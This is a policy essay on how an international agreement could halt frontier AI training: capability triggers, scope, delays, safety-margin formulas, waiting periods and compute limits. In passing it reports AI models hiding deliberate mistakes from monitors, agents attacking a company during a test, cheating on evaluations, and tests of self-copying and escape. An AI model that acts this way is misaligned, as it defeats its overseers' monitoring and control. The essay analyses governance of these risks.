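An agreement can reduce both problems by letting the panel decide only uncertain results. The margin of error in that example was about 15 percentage points, or six projects, so the rule could start a halt automatically at 27 or more successes, clear the model at 13 or fewer, and send anything in between to the panel. A company that argued its score down from 27 to 26 would only replace the automatic halt with a hearing, and arguing it down from 14 to 13 would only avoid a hearing the company would probably have won.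 Capturing the panel would also be less useful, because the panel could not overrule a clear result.

The panel would need a separate power to respond to a dangerous capability that the agreement does not list. It could declare a short halt if it published its reasons and a second team began testing immediately. To extend the halt, the parties would have to add the capability to the agreement, with a threshold that applied to all of them.

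## What should stop, how soon, and with what safety margin?

Whether a rule or a panel starts the halt, every company in the agreement needs to know which work to stop. The narrowest halt would cover only the model that triggered it. Wider halts would cover similar models, all frontier training, or the use of new models in AI research.

| Scope | What stops | What continues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
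| The model that met the trigger | Its training, release and internal use | All other models, including rivals' | A close relative may soon have the same capability |
| Similar models at every company | The same work on models of like design, size or data | Models that differ enough | Companies will dispute what "similar" means |
| All frontier training | Pretraining and reinforcement learning meant to match or beat the best model | Existing products, small models, research on methods | Companies can restart later with better methods |
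| AI research done by new models | Use of recent models to build their successors | Training, and research with older models | Outsiders struggle to see what a model is working on |

The right scope for a halt depends on the capability that triggers it. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the main dangers are that someone misuses or steals it, or that another company releases an equally capable one. Stopping work on that model and similar ones would address most of these dangers. If the trigger is automated AI research, the halt must also cover the company's internal use of its models.

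An order to stop only pretraining would accomplish little. A company could continue reinforcement learning on its already pretrained models, which can give them dangerous skills. It could also have its best model look for better training methods for the postponed run. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, during which other research continues, will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the postponement will be slightly longer.

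For a complete stop, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers. An auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a run counted as frontier training, because any training would break the rule. But the rule would also stop safety research that needs computing power, so the paper proposes it only as a stopgap. Later, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

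Any halt that lets safety work continue needs a way to tell that work apart from work that makes models more capable. Alaga and Schuett would stop fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a model that failed its tests, yet they also recommend fine-tuning to make that model safer. Lifland and colleagues would have companies publish the code and results from their safety computing, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used that computing to improve capabilities would then give the improvement to its rivals. But some honest safety research also makes models more capable, and publishing it would help developers outside the agreement.

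### Existing models and unfinished runs

After training stops, the company still has the model that met the trigger, and often several earlier versions of it. Alaga and Schuett recommend cutting the model off from outside networks as soon as testers discover the capability. They also recommend protecting it against theft, eventually well enough to stop a foreign state. According to Westover, AI companies' current security would not keep states from stealing their methods. The declaring body should therefore have a list of every copy of the model, with digital fingerprints, and the company should keep as few copies as it can. Weaker models already on sale could stay in use.

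Deleting the weights would be safer still, but testers would lose the evidence behind the halt. The developer would also lose an asset worth billions of dollars, even if the finding that triggered the halt later proved wrong, and inspectors could not easily confirm that it had destroyed every copy. Deletion should be a last resort, for example when a company cannot secure a model that can design a pathogen.

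Companies should also stop runs that are already under way. If they could finish them, they would have a reason to start new ones whenever a halt looked likely. Developers save copies of a model at regular points during training, so they can resume from the latest copy and lose little except time. Testers should examine that copy before the company stores it, because a partly trained model may also meet the trigger. Alaga and Schuett want developers to plan for pauses by lining up other projects for idle computers and not promising release dates.

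### How long it takes to stop

A model can cross the trigger level the day after a test. Suppose that testers examine each company's best model every three months. In the worst case, the delay between crossing the trigger and stopping might look like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next test | 3 months |
| Testing, including a check by a second team | 1 month |
| Voting and hearing an appeal | 1 month |
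| Stopping work and confirming that every company has stopped | 1 month |
| **Total** | **6 months** |

These figures are invented but reasonable. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its warning about Astra to a formal finding, even with full access to its own model.

Monthly tests would cut two months from the total. Routine checks on computing use could shorten the last step. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose regularly how they divide their computing between customers, safety work and capability research, and an independent auditor to verify the figures. If auditors were already doing this when a halt began, they would know what normal use looked like and could confirm a stop much sooner.

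But some delay will remain. Westover says that a plan to stop only when danger is near is like driving towards a cliff and braking close to the edge. The brakes may be weaker than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

### Calculating the margin

The trigger has to be low enough that models are still below the dangerous level when training stops. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used similar reasoning. It limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, which would give other governments time to respond.

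For AI, let D be the capability level thought dangerous, d the number of months in which capability doubles, and T the total delay in months. If the best model is at the trigger level, L, when the delay begins, capability will double T/d times before the halt takes effect. By then the best models will have reached L × 2^(T/d). Setting this equal to D and solving for L gives:

**L = D / 2^(T/d)**

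Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can succeed half the time at research tasks that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles 6/4 = 1.5 times during a six-month delay, which multiplies it by about 2.8. The trigger should therefore be 160/2.8, or about 57 hours. The table gives the trigger for other delays and doubling times.

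| Doubling time | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 79 hours | 39 hours | 9 hours |
| 4 months | 95 hours | 57 hours | 20 hours |
| 7 months | 119 hours | 88 hours | 49 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives both the shortest and the longest doubling times. METR calculated that models' 50% time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every seven months since 2019. In March it corrected its method, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, so the recent doubling time is probably somewhat longer than 89 days. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% time horizon. Anthropic's June essay also gives roughly four months.

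Progress may have sped up since then. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If growth in time horizons sped up equally, the doubling time would fall from four months to two, and the trigger for a six-month delay would fall from 57 hours to 20. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the trigger between about 41 hours and 7 hours. These figures are rough because METR studied only one company and its estimate was not about time horizons.

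In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks such figures exaggerate both AI's current ability and its growth. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that real research is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If the trigger concerns automated AI research, such records are arguably the better measure, and they would justify a narrower margin. But the companies control these records, so auditors would have to check them first.

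METR can't yet reliably measure any of the triggers in the six-month column. The lowest is 39 hours, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Depending on how METR scored cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol was either far below a 57-hour trigger or already past it. Testers would need many more tasks that take a person one or two weeks. Such tasks are expensive to write, and finding out how long they take means paying skilled people to attempt them.

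### If progress jumps or accelerates

The formula assumes that capability grows steadily, but a new training method might triple capability between two tests. To allow for this, the drafters could divide the trigger by three, lowering it from 57 hours to 19. Nobody knows how large a jump to plan for, though, and a large allowance could put the trigger below what existing models can do.

Some progress looks like a sudden jump because outsiders see only the models that companies release. thezvi notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. Adding METR's data on internal models makes the pattern look more like a general acceleration. Regularly testing unreleased models would therefore make surprises less likely.

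Gradual acceleration also uses up the margin. If capability doubles every four months in the first half of a six-month delay and every two months in the second half, it doubles 2.25 times instead of 1.5. The trigger then has to be set at about 34 hours.

How far the acceleration could go is in dispute. Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that AI self-improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also says that he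 could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

If Cotra is right, any fixed margin based on past doubling times will soon be too narrow. An agreement could deal with this by requiring the trigger to be recalculated every few months, and an immediate test when a company's research suddenly speeds up.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a milder response that could begin automatically at a lower level of capability. A company may finish and test a new model but may not use it to improve later models until a fixed time has passed. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. His company, Anthropic, is trying a 14-day wait that exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic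 itself draws the line between such work and capability research.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much each wait would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The effect can exceed the length of a single wait because the rule holds back each new model. These estimates are medians of wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic follows the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei's wording would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by making a series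 of small upgrades.

If the trigger is automated AI research, a wait has a further advantage, because testers can examine a model before it starts the work that worries them. Sixty days might be enough for two teams to test the model and a panel to vote, but 14 days probably would not be. Training would continue during the wait, as would research with older models. A wait would not stop a model from helping a terrorist, because the rule restricts only the model's use in AI research.

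Members of the AI Futures Project favour stronger limits. Lifland and colleagues suggest that, for AI research, companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare such lags with a cap on the share of compute used for capability research. They consider the cap about as good or slightly better, but would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately while the lag has more lasting benefits. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement) by a year.

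All these estimates come from one group, and Naam argues that the group overestimates how fast AI will progress. If progress is slower than forecast, the same rules could have quite different effects.

Slower growth in computing power during an investigation would also allow a higher trigger. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task AI can complete as a product of computing power and better methods. Halving the growth rate of computing power in this model also halves the growth rate of task length, so a four-month doubling time would become eight months. If this slowdown took effect halfway through the six-month delay, task length would double 1.125 times instead of 1.5, and the trigger could rise from 57 hours to about 73. The model excludes runaway progress from better software alone, so it is least reliable for automated AI research.

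### The cost of too wide a margin

A lower trigger protects against slow decisions and unexpectedly fast progress, but it also stops training sooner. Suppose the drafters chose 16 hours because METR's tasks can measure it. With a four-month doubling time, the best models would reach 16 hours about 13 months before they reached 160 hours. If stopping takes six months, training would stop about seven months earlier than necessary, and people would wait that much longer for any medicines and tools the next models might produce.

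An early halt might also waste time that would be more useful later. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pausing too soon freezes development when safety efforts have less effect, and prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. It instead recommends limits that governments can tighten or loosen, such as a cap on computing power that rises over time.

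Developers outside the agreement could use the extra months to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If a halt bound only American companies, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they would have less to copy. Starting such a halt seven months too early might therefore not give away the whole lead.

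### Why a halt needs a review date

A wide margin does less harm if the parties must regularly reconsider the halt. Finke discusses a fixed term that ends with a vote on whether to extend it. Everyone can tell when such a term has ended, and earlier treaties provide good precedents. However, developers who expect the halt to lapse can use the term to prepare to expand, and anyone who wants to influence the vote knows when to apply pressure. Finke recommends setting up a new organisation at the start of the term and having it specify, by the end, the conditions under which development could safely continue.

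Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. A permanent ban could make sense for a system that nobody should ever build, but it makes much less sense as an automatic response to a test result that may be a false alarm.

The parties also need a plan for restarting. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. A sudden burst of training could cause this. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if governments lift it suddenly or companies evade it, and if progress can return largely to where it would have been. Companies that kept buying chips during a six-month halt could begin much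 larger runs on the day it ended, and might pass the dangerous level before the next test.

It would be safer to lift the restrictions in stages, with a test at each stage. Governments could adapt two caps from *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, one on a company's total computing for research and development, and one on each training run as extra protection against evasion. They could raise both caps at each stage if the tests gave no cause for concern.

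Each review should also update the margin. Suppose the parties chose an 88-hour trigger when capability was doubling every seven months, and the doubling time then fell to four months. The best models would go from 88 hours to 160 in about three and a half months, but testing, voting and stopping could still take six months.

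## Is it wiser to wait for a trigger or to restrict training now?

Models could go from the trigger level to the dangerous level before governments managed to halt training. One way to avoid that risk is to restrict training now, without first showing that any model is dangerous. People on both sides think advanced AI could be catastrophic. They disagree mainly about how often a trigger would fail and how much a country or company would lose by stopping early.

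### The case for waiting

If governments wait, people keep getting better models, and whatever medicines and tools come from them, until someone shows that the next model is dangerous. An immediate halt takes those benefits away even if the danger turns out to be decades off.

Waiting also makes agreement easier, because people with opposite forecasts can sign the same text and nobody has to give up anything they are doing when they sign. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that the agreement also helps companies plan. A company that expects its models to reach the trigger in two years knows it has that long to secure its weights, and can hire accordingly.

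A later halt might also achieve more. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little to study. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Some supporters of waiting add that more capable models could help with safety research, and one guesses that this could make a halt ten times as useful. They also expect clearer evidence of danger to make governments willing to halt for longer.

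The argument that researchers need models to study is now a weaker reason to wait. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers already have systems worth studying. He concludes that companies should slow down, but not that they should halt. Supporters of waiting can still reply that next year's models will teach researchers more than this year's, but they could make the same argument every year until a model is dangerous.

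The ease of signing also has a drawback. Some governments would sign because they expected never to have to halt training, and they would learn what they had to give up only when a model neared the trigger. Anthropic was in a similar position when it withdrew its promise to pause, partly because of competition.

### Why MIRI's researchers limit compute instead

A capability trigger can't take effect until a model has the capability, so MIRI's draft treaty relies mainly on limits on training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They think setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so they set it low. The ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B,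 two open models from 2025, used roughly four and five times that amount.

This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also makes compute limits hard to set. If nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, any limit is a guess, and one low enough to be safe will probably forbid many harmless models. The main advantage of a compute limit is that an inspector can refuse a training run before it starts, while a tester can only examine a model that at least partly exists.

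The timing matters because nobody can reliably get rid of a dangerous model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A government that deleted every copy of such a model might have no way to prove it to a rival. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Inspectors would therefore have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres, which Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

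Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. By that definition, a model might already be too dangerous to exist when it reaches a trigger that the drafters thought left a wide safety margin. This objection is strong against a trigger based on automated AI research but weaker against one based on hacking, because OpenAI has given selected customers a model it rates as Critical, and defenders have used it to find flaws.

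### Is there already enough evidence to stop?

Westover argues that pacing should not depend on showing that a particular model is dangerous. Even if a "magic box" could determine with certainty whether releasing a model in a given way would cause direct harm, he thinks it would be a mistake to act only when the box predicted harm. Someone might steal the methods of a company that was close to building a dangerous model and finish building it. Companies would also have a reason not to release models, or not to test them on tasks where they might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI could do.

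His next objection is that people find it hard to believe a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous. A company that slows down today, at its own expense, shows that it is serious. A future stop also has no date, so it might surprise governments and leave them too little time to negotiate with one another.

A binding agreement with inspections and penalties would answer part of this, because other parties would not have to trust a company's promises. A halt that covered training and internal use would also be broader than the schemes Westover criticises, which only block dangerous releases. But neither would prevent someone from stealing a company's methods before any model reached the trigger.

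Westover thinks there is already enough evidence that developing AI at maximum speed is unsafe. He cites the Hugging Face break-in and embarrassing security failures, including one reported in October in which researchers from a cybersecurity start-up got inside Anthropic. These incidents support his claim, but they don't show how much slower companies should go, and a critic could reasonably conclude only that companies should fix their security first. Westover himself says weak security doesn't obviously mean companies should pause now, since they might do better to continue until AI can help secure their systems, and pause then.

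The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that anyone can tell where the danger begins. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines someone driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, but he thinks the November details amount to slowing only to 85. He says the driver needs to stop. If he is right that the danger point can't be located, better ways to halt training would not help much, and neither would a more carefully calculated safety margin.

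Supporters of waiting used to have a good reply to such fears: they could set the trigger very low. In 2023 some of them proposed halting when a model could complete 10 of 12 tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own. They argued that a model would pass that test long before it could escape from its testers or deceive them. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked a real company during a test, and Astra has hidden most of its deliberate mistakes from monitors when OpenAI told it to. These models might have passed the 2023 test before they could do these things. The low trigger would then have worked, but training would already have stopped. A trigger with a wide enough margin may therefore mean halting immediately.

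### Amodei's case against a general pause

Amodei argues that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable because democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

His third reason is the most important. If companies can make advanced AI safe with care and perhaps an extra year or two, a long halt would delay enormous benefits for little gain. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone would fail however well it was run. He therefore wants to pause and negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.

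In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei does not really argue for his claim that companies can make the risks very small. Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that is weak evidence about much more capable ones. Lifland's estimate that making a superintelligent system safe would take many years is also a judgment, since nobody has done it. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades.

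### How governments could lose the power to stop

A government that waits for a trigger assumes it will still be able to stop training when the trigger is met. Barnett examines 15 ways it might lose that ability, sorted into four groups, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| What could go wrong | Examples | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| They lose track of chips | Smugglers move chips in secret; more countries learn to make them | With difficulty |
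| Compute limits stop working | Better training methods; new kinds of AI that need less training | Almost impossible in both examples |
| Someone builds a dangerous model | A company trains it, releases it, or lets it operate on its own | Almost impossible |
| Politics turns against a halt | The public comes to depend on AI; AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections | Dependence with difficulty; the others more easily |

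Better training methods are probably the clearest example. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and governments can detect any run above 10²⁴. Someone could train the model undetected once the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 100, which would take about four years at the slower rate and a little over one at the faster rate. A single consumer chip might eventually be enough, and limits on computing power would then no longer work.

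A conditional agreement could make some of these problems worse. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban might stockpile chips so they could keep training in secret after it began. An agreement that announced a halt but didn't track chips from the start would give them both a reason and the time to do this.

Barnett's argument still doesn't require an immediate halt. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips. Governments could start tracking those chips without stopping any training runs. Barnett says his recommendations would preserve the option of a halt with relatively minor drawbacks today. He urges governments to act soon because they may be unable to tell when they have passed the point of no return.

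### What a country could lose by stopping too early

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, opposes a pause on both practical and political grounds. In March he published an essay subtitled "'Pausing AI' is bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. ChinaTalk's interview with him, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, makes the case that a pause wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might. In a later essay on pacing, he warned against halting and then having to resume in a worse position.

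A country that stopped alone could easily end up in that position. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Westover thinks it would take longer if Chinese companies had less to copy. The United States could use up its lead only once, so a six-month pause in early 2027 might leave it with none when a model came close to the trigger. A joint halt avoids much of this problem, because neither side gains on the other if both comply. But Scher and colleagues expect that a halt binding only the United States and China would still give the next closest developer a chance to catch up, probably within a couple of years.

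Halting before most people see any danger is politically risky, because the halt would be unpopular and its failure could make a second one impossible. Some supporters of waiting also fear that a public campaign for a pause would make AI a partisan issue and leave governments unable to pass even modest rules. Some advocates of an immediate halt argue instead that a first pause would make a later one easier by establishing inspections, habits and a precedent. This is plausible if the first pause achieves something and ends in an orderly way, but much less so if it collapses.

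There is some precedent for acting before anyone has proved harm. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on limits for experiments with new DNA technologies. Homeland Security Newswire points out that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. The biologists also had far less money at stake than AI companies have now.

Enforcing a very long halt could be dangerous. As training methods improved, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers, and some opponents fear that an authority powerful enough to do this worldwide could become a tyranny. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think this risk is smaller than that of the current path. They would also restrict research, which is another form of intrusion, partly to slow the improvements in training methods that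 would require inspectors to monitor more machines.

### When is restricting now worth the cost?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the trigger's reliability. Let p be the probability that a dangerous model will appear in the next few years, and m the probability that the trigger would miss it or stop training too late. Let D be the damage that restricting now would prevent, and C the cost of restricting now, including lost benefits and any lost lead. Leaving aside the cost of the later halt, restricting now is better when:

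**p × m × D > C**

Suppose D is $10 trillion and C is $500 billion. A person who puts p at 10% should restrict now only if the trigger would fail more than half the time. For a person who puts p at 50%, that threshold drops to 10% of the time. Two people could therefore agree about how well a trigger works and still choose different policies.

Now suppose only one country restricts training and its rivals' models still cause half the damage, so D falls to $5 trillion. The second person should then restrict only if the trigger would fail more than 20% of the time. The first should wait even if the trigger were almost certain to fail. So Amodei and Lifland's dispute about China matters as much as their dispute about safety.

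### Designs that combine the two

Several designs impose some restrictions now and others only if a trigger fires, so governments don't have to choose between doing nothing until then and banning frontier training immediately.

| Design | Objections it answers | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A compute threshold decides whose models get tested | Nobody can predict a model's abilities before training; testing everyone would burden small developers | Better methods weaken the threshold; a dangerous model may exist before the halt begins |
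| A waiting period now, with a full halt later | A promise to stop later is hard to believe; governments need practice | Thieves can still steal models; a short wait may change little |
| A halt begins unless the developer shows that training is safe | Tests can miss a capability; training continues when evidence is unclear | Nobody can yet judge such a claim on principle; sceptics may not sign |
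| Governments track chips now and decide about a halt later | They may lose the power to stop; an early halt may waste a lead | Danger may arrive before they decide |

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses a compute threshold to decide which models to test, and tests them at intervals during training. These tests reveal an ability sooner than tests of a finished product would, though they don't predict what the model will be able to do. Regulators would have to lower the threshold as methods improved. They would also need to account for models that become more capable when companies let them run for longer, because a threshold on training compute doesn't count that extra computing.

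Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model works on its successors would constrain companies from the start, so others could see whether they complied. Lifland considers even Anthropic's 14-day experiment worthwhile as practice, but Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. If six more generations of models stood between today's AI and a dangerous one, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. A capability trigger could lengthen the wait when it mattered most, because a confirmed result would automatically extend it until the parties decided whether to halt training as well.

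A rule could halt training unless the developer shows that it is safe, so that weak tests and missing evidence would no longer favour the developer. But if nobody can make a convincing safety case for a very capable model, this amounts to an immediate halt, and people who doubt the danger would have little reason to sign. *We're not ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more gradual version. A pause would end when it was clear how to advance by some amount with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before anyone went further. The essay suggests that the right sequence of pauses and small advances could last for decades. Drafters could keep the support of more sceptics by dividing the burden of proof, so that developers had to show safety only after a model had met an agreed warning sign.

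Governments that disagree about everything else could start by tracking chips, since any of the other designs would require knowing where the chips are. Tracking would also discourage secret stockpiling if it began before the parties announced a future halt. Scher and colleagues describe a version of their treaty that builds up in stages from present conditions to the full ban. Military sites would probably be the hardest part. Barnett notes that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips there, and that even a government with nothing to hide would have to find a way to convince its rivals that it was hiding nothing.
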